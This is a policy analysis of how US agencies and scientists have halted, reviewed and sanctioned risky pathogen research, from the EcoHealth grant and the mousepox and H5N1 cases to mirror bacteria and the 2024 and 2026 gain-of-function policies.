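NIH's first sanction was unrelated to the growth limit. In April 2020, NIH terminated the grant "for convenience" (NIH, 2020), days after telling EcoHealth that it was reviewing allegations of a laboratory leak. The auditors found that convenience was not a valid ground and that NIH had failed to explain how to appeal. NIH withdrew the termination in July and suspended the grant instead, citing reports of serious biosafety concerns in Wuhan.

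The later penalties did concern the disputed experiment. NIH ended the Wuhan institute's part in the grant in August 2022. In September 2023 HHS barred the institute from US federal funding for ten years, after it failed to contest the proposed ban. HHS suspended EcoHealth in May 2024 for failing to monitor virus growth in Wuhan, notify NIH, supply the records and submit its report on time. EcoHealth responded several times and proposed a settlement. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) lists the settlement proposal among its documents. Bloomberg Law's *Group Involved in Wuhan Virus Studies Debarred by US Health Dept* (2025) reports that HHS barred EcoHealth and Daszak for five years in January 2025.

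The suspension does not prove that the virus crossed the limit. HHS called NIH's conclusion that the research had probably broken biosafety rules "undisputed", although the same memorandum describes EcoHealth disputing the growth finding in October 2021. HHS in effect counted the missing notebooks against EcoHealth, which is defensible because the grantee had a duty to provide them.

The suspension also came at least five years after the experiment, so it could not have limited the hazard, though it may make other grantees more careful. NIH's changes to the terms of EcoHealth's grants were more useful for limiting hazards. In June 2020, in a separate grant for work in Southeast Asia, NIAID again required EcoHealth to stop all experiments immediately and notify it if certain results appeared. In August 2022 NIH added inspections of subcontractors' laboratories every six months and progress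 reports twice a year. A result that came just after one of those reports could still go unreported for six months unless someone in the laboratory recognised it and called.

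## Unexpectedly dangerous results: mousepox, bird flu and mirror bacteria

EcoHealth's grant contained a stop rule, but in three other cases nobody had decided in advance which result should halt the work or whom the scientists should tell. Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile produced a virus that killed vaccinated mice. Two teams studying bird flu made strains that spread through the air between ferrets. Biologists who had hoped to build bacteria from mirror-image molecules concluded that nobody should build them. All of these scientists had to improvise, and their options depended mostly on how early they recognised the danger.

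### Mousepox and the decision to publish

The Australian project aimed to control wild mice with an infectious contraceptive, a modified mousepox virus that would turn a mouse's immune system against its own eggs. Mousepox is harmless to people but related to smallpox. To strengthen the effect, Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues added a gene that alters immune responses.

The biosafety committee of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed the plan, as did a government committee on genetic modification, which gave final approval, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. The researchers had told both committees that the virus might suppress immunity and kill the mice, but that this was unlikely because earlier test mice had been genetically resistant to mousepox. Jackson recalled that neither committee raised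 any issue beyond routine containment. The CSIRO committee reviewed the risks to people and the environment, which were small, but apparently nobody asked what a hostile reader might learn from the result.

The virus killed 60% of the infected mice, even though they came from a resistant strain. It also killed vaccinated mice that were fully immune to the original virus, which raised the fear that a similar change could help smallpox overcome its vaccine. The deaths were less surprising than the vaccine's failure, because other scientists had already found that the same gene made a related virus more dangerous to mice. Jackson later counted four earlier papers on similar work with another poxvirus.

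No rule set out whom the researchers should consult before publishing. They asked colleagues in Australia and two eminent smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the result. The head of CSIRO then contacted the Australian government, which did not object because the work had not violated the treaty banning biological weapons. The work passed that test easily because the treaty permits research with a peaceful purpose, but the danger was in what others might do with the information. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes a better reason for the government's decision, which was that another group might otherwise add a similar gene to a contagious virus without realising what it could create.

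The team submitted the paper to the *Journal of Virology* in July 2000. The reviewers and editors raised no concerns about misuse, and the journal published it in February 2001. The result was already public by then, because Ramshaw had mentioned it while talking to *New Scientist* about something else. The security debate overshadowed the project's original aim, and according to Federation of American Scientists material, CSIRO eventually ended the project before completion. The decision seems to have owed more to publicity than to any formal re-review.

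### The Fink report's seven kinds of experiment

The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after its committee's chair, examined three controversial experiments, beginning with mousepox. The committee thought the Australian researchers had been right to publish, because the techniques were already in the literature and other scientists needed to know that such a virus could defeat a vaccine so that they could prepare for it.

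The committee was more worried about the start of the process. It found that no national or international body had the authority to weigh a proposed experiment's potential for misuse before the work began. The National Academies committee recommended that local biosafety committees do this for seven kinds of experiment, those that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a disease agent resistant to useful drugs;
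- make a disease agent more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a disease agent spread more easily;
- change which species it infects;
- help it escape detection;
- turn an agent or toxin into a usable weapon.

The mousepox result fits the first and third classes. Under the proposed system, scientists would mark on their application form whether their project fell into any of the seven. Jackson and Ramshaw might well have marked the virulence class, since they had raised that possibility themselves, but they had little reason to mark the vaccine class. Marking either would probably not have stopped them. The committee wrote that there had been "no obvious reason not to undertake" the studies.

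The committee therefore wanted scientists to discuss the experiments on its list before starting them or, if the work was already done, before publishing it in full. It left the review of manuscripts to scientists and journals, because it feared that vague government restrictions would drive people out of research on defences against biological weapons. It also proposed a national board to advise both scientists and the government. The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose best-known case came in 2011.

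### Bird flu: why the board first wanted details withheld

H5N1 bird flu is often fatal in people but rarely spreads between them. With NIH funding, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. This result was one of two obvious possibilities, but nobody had decided beforehand what to do if it occurred.

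The approval had covered safety in the laboratory. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes rigorous containment at both sites and periodic federal inspections. The board added that a virus with greatly altered properties might need different precautions, and advised a review of the biosafety rules. The existing precautions suited the original virus better than the altered one, and NIH's risk groups have the same weakness.

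Both teams submitted papers in October 2011, to *Science* and *Nature*. In December NSABB recommended that the journals publish the main finding but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reported that the board also expected full publication to lead more laboratories to handle these viruses, making an accidental escape more likely.

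The compromise had a practical flaw because health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks might need the missing details, and no system existed for sharing them with only some people. In its statement of 30 December, included in the National Academies' *Official Statements*, the World Health Organization (WHO) also warned that the research could undermine a new international framework for pandemic preparedness.

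### The votes of March 2012

The researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their findings at a WHO meeting in February, then revised both papers. NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, questioned the researchers and heard a classified briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

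Kawaoka's paper was the easier case because his team had used a hybrid with a milder flu, and the hybrid killed none of the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The board split on two questions about Fouchier's paper.

| Question | Majority (12) | Minority (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the paper? | No. The viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. | Yes. The viruses spread through the air and appeared as lethal as the original. |
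| Would publishing help public health? | Yes. It could improve the monitoring of wild strains and the choice of vaccines, and withholding it could damage international cooperation. | Not soon. Wild viruses might evolve differently, and monitoring was too weak to catch a dangerous strain before it spread. |

The majority was still concerned about misuse and asked that the paper leave out anything that would enable someone to make a virus with both properties. Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the members had come to understand the public-health value better because the researchers could show that viruses already circulating needed few further changes. The lack of any way to share the details selectively probably also influenced the decision. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much each reason counted, since the board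 relied partly on confidential evidence.

A simple majority was a low bar for this decision. Publication cannot be reversed, while withheld details can still be published later, so it would have been reasonable to require broader agreement for release than for delay. Twelve votes out of 18 is exactly two-thirds, so the result would have depended on whether the rule required two-thirds or more than that.

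The board could only advise. Its recommendations went to the NIH director and the health secretary, whose department would then consult the rest of the government (NSABB, 2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### A year without the experiments

In January 2012, between the board's two decisions, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium. They agreed not to try to make H5N1 more transmissible among mammals or to experiment with the strains that already spread between ferrets. They later extended the moratorium and ended it in January 2013.

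The moratorium gave governments time to write rules, and the United States issued its first general policy on dual-use research the day the March meeting opened. But the moratorium didn't address the two papers or the viruses already in freezers, and it covered only the people who signed it. NSABB noted that both teams had used well-known techniques and that laboratories around the world would probably consider similar experiments.

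The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* described stronger measures that Congress could adopt, such as mandatory federal review before publication and licences for researchers, but cautioned that these might reduce the number and quality of studies. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, write that dual-use risks got little attention until the H5N1 dispute, and that the debate has since moved largely from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety.

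### Mirror bacteria: from a funded goal to a warning

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that it could become possible in 10 to 30 years.

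In this case, funders had approved the goal of making mirror cells. About 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). They chose mirror bacteria as a leading candidate, partly because the microbes might make drugs that would not provoke unwanted immune responses. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, said everybody thought the idea was "cool". (*Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, in The Scientist, dates the workshop to 2018. In that article Glass remembers 80 or 90 people attending, but again recalls no objections.) The foundation awarded $3 million in 2019 to a project to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.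 Chinese and German funders also supported mirror biology.

A 1992 letter to *Science*, quoted in *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), had already warned that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life, and that its makers should consider this "in detail before getting started". Scientists had not taken the warning seriously because the technology seemed so remote. By 2019 it was less remote, but Glass recalls that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist attended the workshop, so those who could best judge the project's feasibility had little expertise for judging its risk. Chemists and cell biologists also knew little of each other's progress.

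The reassessment began outside the project. In 2019, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) started funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biological risks that included mirror life. In February 2022 he took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists the same question, and none of them could reassure him. A larger group then spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. One member, Kate Adamala, had shared the project's 2019 grant. She says she is embarrassed that she hadn't raised the risk herself.

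In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life*, along with a 299-page technical report. They argued that mirror bacteria would probably escape many immune defences, which work by recognising molecular shapes, and most of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody be allowed to try to create mirror bacteria, that funders refuse to pay for such work, and that governments prevent production of a few advanced components, such as a complete mirror genome. They wanted no new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules.

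They also rejected the compromise of building a weakened bacterium that could live only in a laboratory. The safeguards could fail through accident or evolution, and once the bacterium existed, other people could make a version without those safeguards.

The warning carries more weight because some authors had wanted to make these organisms and most were at first sceptical of the danger. The case is still inferred from experiments on separate molecules and from general ecology, because nobody can observe a mirror bacterium without first making one.

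### The dissent, and where to draw the line

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would survive badly and compete poorly with ordinary bacteria. David Perrin, a biochemist in British Columbia, disputes the medical argument. He told BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror bacteria are far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research could deprive patients of useful drugs. At least one speaker at a National Academies workshop said it was too early to identify ways to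 reduce the risk.

These critics mostly dispute how likely or how near the disaster is, but even a small chance of it could justify abandoning the bacterium. By the rule of thumb given earlier, if missing a real danger would be 10,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, a chance of about one in 10,000 is enough to justify stopping. This argument deserves suspicion when it rests only on the size of the harm, because a large enough harm could justify banning almost anything. Here, stopping would also sacrifice little, since chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

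The balance is less clear for the steps toward mirror bacteria, and the sharpest dispute is about mirror versions of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. Adamala would stop there, because she thinks the remaining steps would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce medicines more efficiently than chemistry does, and he sees a wide gap between a mirror ribosome and a living cell. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the 2024 warning and co-founded a company working on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that a line drawn just before the worst outcome leaves no room for a small violation. AI developers set alert levels below their thresholds for much the same reason.

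Existing rules give little guidance on where to draw the line, partly because a list of known pathogens cannot include an organism that has never existed. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that oversight based on particular organisms or genetic sequences is poorly suited to synthetic cells, which range from simple chemical mixtures to cells with full genomes.

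### How the call not to build has fared

The voluntary halt appears to have held so far. Two of the 38 authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. BBC Science Focus knew of no active group in July 2026, but neither report could cover undisclosed work.

Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement in 2025 that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. They had met at Asilomar, the California conference centre where geneticists agreed in 1975 to restrict early gene-splicing work. Those restrictions became NIH's 1976 guidelines, which NIH relaxed repeatedly as evidence of safety accumulated, so a halt that scientists begin voluntarily need not be permanent. The historian Luis Campos warns against nostalgia about the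 1975 meeting, saying that participants began to write guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability.

Institutions have since given the scientists' promise some support, though none of their actions amounts to a binding international ban. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Sloan Foundation and other large funders said they would not pay for research leading to them. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that US officials start work on slow measures, such as laws and treaties, alongside quicker ones.

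### What people could still undo

| | Mousepox | Bird flu | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| When serious discussion of misuse or catastrophe began | After the experiment, before submission | After submission to journals | At least a decade before anyone could build one |
| What already existed | The virus, the data and related papers | The viruses and two finished manuscripts | Mirror molecules and some tools for copying them |
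| Who decided | The authors, after consulting experts and the government | Journals and the US government, on NSABB's advice | Scientists and funders, so far voluntarily |
| What remained open | Whether and how to publish | Which details to publish, and whether to continue | Whether anyone ever makes the organism |

Destroying a virus does not erase other people's knowledge of how it was made. Of the three hazards, only mirror bacteria could still be prevented from existing. Because no one had finished the experiment, researchers had the least to give up by stopping, but their decision also rested on the weakest direct evidence.

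Even this opportunity shrinks with time, because ordinary research on mirror molecules and synthetic cells continues, for good reasons, and each advance removes some of the difficulty of making mirror bacteria, which now protects everyone. Oehm says some possible stopping points are already eroding, before anyone has decided whether they matter.

### Why review at publication comes late

The National Academies committee pointed out in 2004 that by the time scientists submit a paper, they may have described the work to colleagues or presented early results at conferences. If a journal refuses the paper, the authors can try another, and the committee counted well over 10,000 life-science journals worldwide. In the bird flu case, even the advice to withhold details revealed that someone had made H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. NSABB concluded that overseers should identify such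 problems early in the research.

Defenders of late review reply that some risks appear only in the results. They have a point about mousepox. Two committees examined the plan, and neither could reasonably have predicted that the vaccine would fail. Screening strict enough to catch that project at admission would also have blocked a great deal of harmless work.

But oversight can also happen between a project's approval and its manuscript. The mousepox researchers had named a lethal virus as a possible outcome in their application, so either committee could have approved the work on condition that they stop and report if resistant mice began to die. NIH could have decided how to handle a positive result before it funded the bird flu experiments. Conditions like these add little work when the result is harmless. They cannot cover an outcome that nobody has imagined, so researchers also need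 a general duty to report surprises.

With mirror bacteria, waiting for the result would mean creating the hazard to assess it. Scientists can still test parts of the argument safely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, is among those offering grants to study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, on condition that nobody makes the bacteria or anything close to them. Strong immune responses across many species would support Perrin's doubts and weaken the case for a permanent ban.

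## US rules for halting and re-reviewing life-science projects

Since 2014, US policy has required scientists to watch for signs that their own projects are becoming dangerous. The early rules mainly required them to refer such a project to a committee. The current policy, which the White House approved on 20 July 2026, requires them to stop work in three situations. It mainly targets dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. Scientists who find that their work may have become DGOF must report it within 24 hours, and the government can punish those who fail to recognise it.

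### The rules from 2012 to 2017

The March 2012 policy, issued during the bird flu controversy, gave most of the work to funding agencies. They had to search their current and proposed projects for research that used a listed pathogen or toxin and might produce a listed effect. If the research was of concern, the agency and the institution agreed on a plan to limit the risk. If no plan limited the risk enough, the agency could classify the research, withdraw its funding, or ask the scientists to leave details out of their publications.

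The 2014 policy kept the same lists but had the scientist make the first judgement. A scientist who noticed that an ongoing project might now qualify had to refer it to the institution's review entity (IRE). This started the process described earlier, which could take up to five months.

In 2017 the government added a stricter review for a much smaller class of research, on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". Scientists had made these pathogens more transmissible or more virulent, and they could probably spread out of control among people and make many of them seriously ill. An HHS panel reviewed proposals for such research before an agency funded them, and saw only a handful in the first few years. Because the framework focused on the funding decision, what a scientist had to do about unexpected results after funding depended mostly on the terms of the grant, such as EcoHealth's tenfold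 limit.

| Policy | Research covered | When an ongoing project changed | Who decided whether it continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 agents, seven effects | The funding agency looked for problems in its own reviews | Funding agency |
| 2014 | The same | The scientist referred the project to the IRE | IRE and funding agency |
| 2017 | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Mostly whatever the grant required | Funding agency, after departmental review |
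| 2024 | A longer list, plus any pathogen that scientists might make capable of causing a pandemic | The scientist halted work and told the agency, institution and IRE | Funding agency, after departmental review in the riskiest cases |
| 2026 | Any biological agent, judged by the possible harm | The scientist halts work, and has 24 hours to report possible DGOF | Funding agency, which may not fund DGOF |

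### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid of two strains of SARS-CoV-2. They had combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with the rest of an early 2020 strain to test whether the protein explained why Omicron caused milder illness. In a type of mouse that is very vulnerable to the virus, the hybrid killed 80% of infected animals, the early strain killed 100%, and Omicron killed none.

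The university said it had made the virus less dangerous, since the hybrid killed fewer mice than the early strain did. Critics compared the hybrid with Omicron, which was far less lethal. Both comparisons are accurate. The dispute resembles the one over EcoHealth's "wild type" condition, because the 2017 framework did not specify which parent of a hybrid to use as the baseline.

The university and its funder, NIAID, also disagreed about whether the university should have disclosed the experiment. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work. But Emily Erbelding, an official at NIAID, told the news site STAT that the team's grant applications had not described the experiment and that its progress reports had not made clear what it was doing. She said NIAID would have wanted to discuss the work beforehand, to see whether it needed departmental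 review. The university replied that it had no duty to disclose the experiments because it had paid for them itself, and that NIAID's money had only helped to develop the tools.

The university's argument about funding was a plausible reading of rules that applied to federally funded research, but it was a weaker reason for not asking, since a phone call would have taken little effort. It was also debatable whether SARS-CoV-2 was deadly enough to fall under the framework. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that month that draft guidelines from the government's biosecurity advisers would extend review to pathogens with low fatality rates, because COVID-19 had caused global devastation despite its low fatality rate.

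### The 2024 policy required a halt

*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) adopted that advice. Its stricter category covered pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably and cause "moderate to severe disease", and it no longer mattered how harmless the starting organism had been. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal.

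The policy also addressed the university's argument about money by directing institutions with federal funding to oversee risky research, whoever paid for it, and to report each year how many such studies they had.

A scientist who realised partway through an experiment that it might be in scope was to halt further work, notify the funding agency and the institution, and contact the IRE. The scientist and the IRE then weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan to limit the risks. The funding agency aimed to finish its review within 90 days and could let the work resume if the benefits justified the risks. A scientist who disagreed with the IRE could appeal within the institution.

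This design was workable, but there was little time to test it. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. Officials took more than 14 months to do so.

### Three halts in the 2026 policy

The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy bars agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Research that could produce one of the seven outcomes listed in the policy is "potential DGOF" research. Agencies may fund it only after a new national board, which provides independent third-party review, has checked that it is not DGOF.

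Suppose a laboratory has a grant to study a mild livestock virus, and the board never reviewed the project because nobody thought it raised concerns. While planning next year's experiments, the lead scientist realises that one of them might let the virus infect other species. The scientist should halt the research, analyse its risks and benefits with the institutional review entity (IRE), and inform the funding agency. The policy sets no deadline for these steps.

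Suppose instead that the board reviewed the project and the agency funded it with a plan for limiting the risk. Another group then publishes a finding that makes the laboratory's strain look more dangerous. The policy calls for a halt if "the research or context changes" in a way that raises the risk, so the new finding is grounds for a halt even though nothing in the laboratory has changed. The scientist notifies the IRE, the agency and the institution's designated contact for DGOF, and they decide whether to adjust the plan or seek another review.

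If a test shows that the virus can already infect a new species and that an outbreak could do serious damage, the research may now be DGOF. The scientist must then halt it immediately and notify the same three parties within 24 hours, whether or not the board has reviewed the project.

The second rule fills a gap by covering changes in the outside world, but it relies on the scientist to notice them. An IRE must check each board-reviewed project at least once a year, so it may catch what the scientist missed. As under the 2014 rules, projects admitted as low-risk get no such check.

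The first rule has a very low threshold, because it applies even to research that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research". Under the policy, an outcome is potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". If that meant 10%, a scientist would have to halt a project with a 10% chance of turning into research that has a 10% chance of a dangerous result, an overall chance of 1%. The possible harm to society must also be significant, which should exclude most projects, but someone has to judge that for each project.

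The 2024 policy allowed risky work to resume with safeguards after a halt. The largest change in the 2026 policy is that no safeguard can make a project eligible for federal money once officials decide it is DGOF. The scientist must then change the experiment or drop it. The 2024 policy also let a department suspend its rules for 180 days at a time in an emergency. The 2026 policy offers only a faster review, within 30 days, for emergencies and national security. It does not mention appeals, and it sets no deadline for deciding whether a halted project may restart.

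### Who makes the decision

Supporters of the policy mostly praise the new board. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote that funding agencies would no longer assess their own work, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*. NIH's handling of the EcoHealth project supports his argument, since NIH never sent it to the department for review. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed an independent overseer, and GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, notes that bills introduced in both houses in March 2025 would have created an independent board.

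The new board is less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, it can include government officials, and it only makes recommendations for the agency to consider. But it must publish its members' names and report on its recommendations every year, so an agency that often ignored it would attract attention. An expert quoted in Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. EcoHealth's case is a reasonable example of the gap, but there is no detailed answer yet on who will choose the members.

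### Penalties and audits

A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding immediately and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. The agency may also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's. The five-year bar is a smaller change than it looks, because the 2024 policy already threatened the loss of current and future funding, including for other life-science research at the same institution, and named no maximum. The 2026 text is more notable for explicitly listing failure "to recognize and report" unanticipated DGOF research as grounds for these penalties.

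Grant terms must also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. That word matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. The Act counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a scientist who avoids looking at a worrying result could be liable. An honest mistake would not count as knowing, but the policy's own penalties are not limited to knowing violations.

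The audits of scientists' declarations that a proposal raises no DGOF concern could catch some false statements. If the board audited the maximum of 25% a year, a laboratory that submitted four false declarations would have a 68% chance of having at least one audited (1 − 0.75^4). At 5%, the chance would be 19%. The policy sets no minimum, so the board could audit none.

### From lists of agents to possible harm

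The 2014 policy covered 15 agents. The 2024 policy's lower category covered every agent on the government's select agent list (the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins), everything in NIH's risk group 4 and most of risk group 3. The 2026 policy covers any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can harm a living organism. The official text calls this change a move from a list-based to a risk-based approach, although the stricter category of the 2024 policy already had no fixed list.

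The seven outcomes that can make research DGOF are close to those in the 2004 Fink report. The policy leaves out turning an agent into a weapon, and adds making a population more susceptible to an agent and re-creating an extinct one. Most cases depend on the further test of "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses linked to an important farm product.

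A test based on consequences avoids the gaps in such lists, and the policy mentions mirror organisms by name. But such a test makes it harder for scientists to know in advance whether the policy covers their work. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could prove anything "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. Her claim about motive is hard to test, but she is right that the definition covers a very wide range of work. Every institution with federal life-science funding must check all of its life-science research against that definition.

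The choice of approach can matter a great deal for tuberculosis research. The 2024 policy explicitly left the tuberculosis bacterium off its list, even though the bacterium is in risk group 3. A policy based on outcomes has no such exemption, and much tuberculosis research concerns drug resistance, one of the seven outcomes. An agency could combine the two approaches by publishing a list of agents and experiments it presumes safe and having scientists assess only the rest.

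### Research done only on computers

The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when it aims to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines biology with artificial intelligence.

The 2024 policy did not regulate such research either, but it encouraged institutions to review computer models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen, and to plan how to share the results. The newer policy contains no similar advice. Concentrating on the laboratory is reasonable because a design cannot infect anyone until someone builds it, but a halt at that stage protects people only if the builder follows US rules. To test their filtering, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned an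 openly available protein model until it regained a dangerous ability. A laboratory that did the same would have no duty under the newer policy to stop before releasing the model.

### Deadlines for the missing guidance

The policy leaves many details to guidance from each agency and sets inconsistent deadlines for it. One passage gives agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, while another gives departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027. The board was due within 90 days, by 18 October. Each date would be eight days later if counted from 28 July, when HHS's *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026) announced the policy.

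By early December 2026, NIH had apparently published neither its guidance nor the names of the board's members. The biosafety rules it proposed in August are separate. Institutions are still expected to comply with the policy, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). A scientist who finds a dangerous result in December must therefore notify the university's DGOF contact, but the university has until mid-January to appoint one.

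The delay also affects projects that NIH had already paused, because the agency will lift that pause only when both the guidance and the new review system are in place.

### What the 2014 pause cost

In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It asked scientists already funded for such work to pause it voluntarily. The halt did not cover ordinary testing of natural strains, and an agency could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

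The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH eventually let ten of them continue. Some of the first exemptions went to teams developing mice that could catch MERS. Other scientists needed these mice to test drugs and vaccines. The number of exemptions suggests that the original definition was too broad, but the government corrected some of the errors within months.

The White House had promised to end the pause when it adopted a new policy for this kind of research. Its advisers reported in May 2016, and guidance followed in January 2017. NIH could resume funding only in December 2017, 38 months after the pause began, when HHS adopted the review framework described above. Across the 11 projects without exemptions, the pause adds up to about 35 project-years of lost or redirected work.

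Nobody can know which accidents, if any, the pause prevented. It did give the government a reason to finish writing the framework, but the work went slowly. In the meantime, officials had to decide case by case what the pause covered. As a result, NIAID asked EcoHealth for its own opinion on whether the pause covered its work, and then accepted the answer.

### The suspensions of 2025

The executive order of May 2025 told agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research until the new policy was ready. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while several other experts called its wording vague and too broad. In June, NIH told scientists to report any work that matched the order's definition, including unfunded collaborations. They had 13 days to do so, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain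 of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. Senator Rand Paul, who has repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent oversight agency, welcomed the announcement.

In July 2025 NIH announced that it was suspending 40 projects. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. Their objections carry weight because these critics wanted stricter rules.

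About half of the suspended projects concerned tuberculosis. Treatment Action Group, a non-profit that campaigns for better HIV and tuberculosis treatment, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards, more than the press had reported earlier. NIH had flagged 12 of them under the order's clause on resistance to treatments and vaccines. The group describes the projects as basic research on how the bacterium interacts with the immune system, aimed at finding new drugs and vaccines. It also reports that an NIH official's letter to the White House listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

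Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so a more resistant strain would be serious. But the disease spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so it is unlikely to cause the sudden outbreaks that most supporters of the policy worry about. Some of the other suspensions are harder to explain. 虎嗅网 reports that NIH stopped antibody projects that targeted deadly viruses but did not use them. The 2024 policy had said that studies of antibody treatments would not usually fall into its strictest category.

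All 40 projects were still paused in July 2026. Together they had lost up to 40 years of work, more than the 35 years lost by the projects not exempted from the earlier pause. If none has restarted since, the total reached about 57 years by early December. The 40 projects are a small share of NIH's tens of thousands of grants, but the delay affects individual laboratories, which may lose staff and have to repeat experiments.

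Both pauses ended, or will end, when officials finish writing rules. Under either pause, a scientist with a harmless project could resume it early only by getting an exemption. A broad halt is easier to defend if officials review each project by a fixed date, starting with those least likely to be dangerous.

### Does punishment encourage reporting?

Supporters of strict penalties can point to EcoHealth, which faced no serious consequences for its late report until years later. A scientist who might lose five years of funding has a strong reason to read the rules, train the staff and look at results promptly. The 24-hour deadline also makes clear that waiting for an annual progress report is too late.

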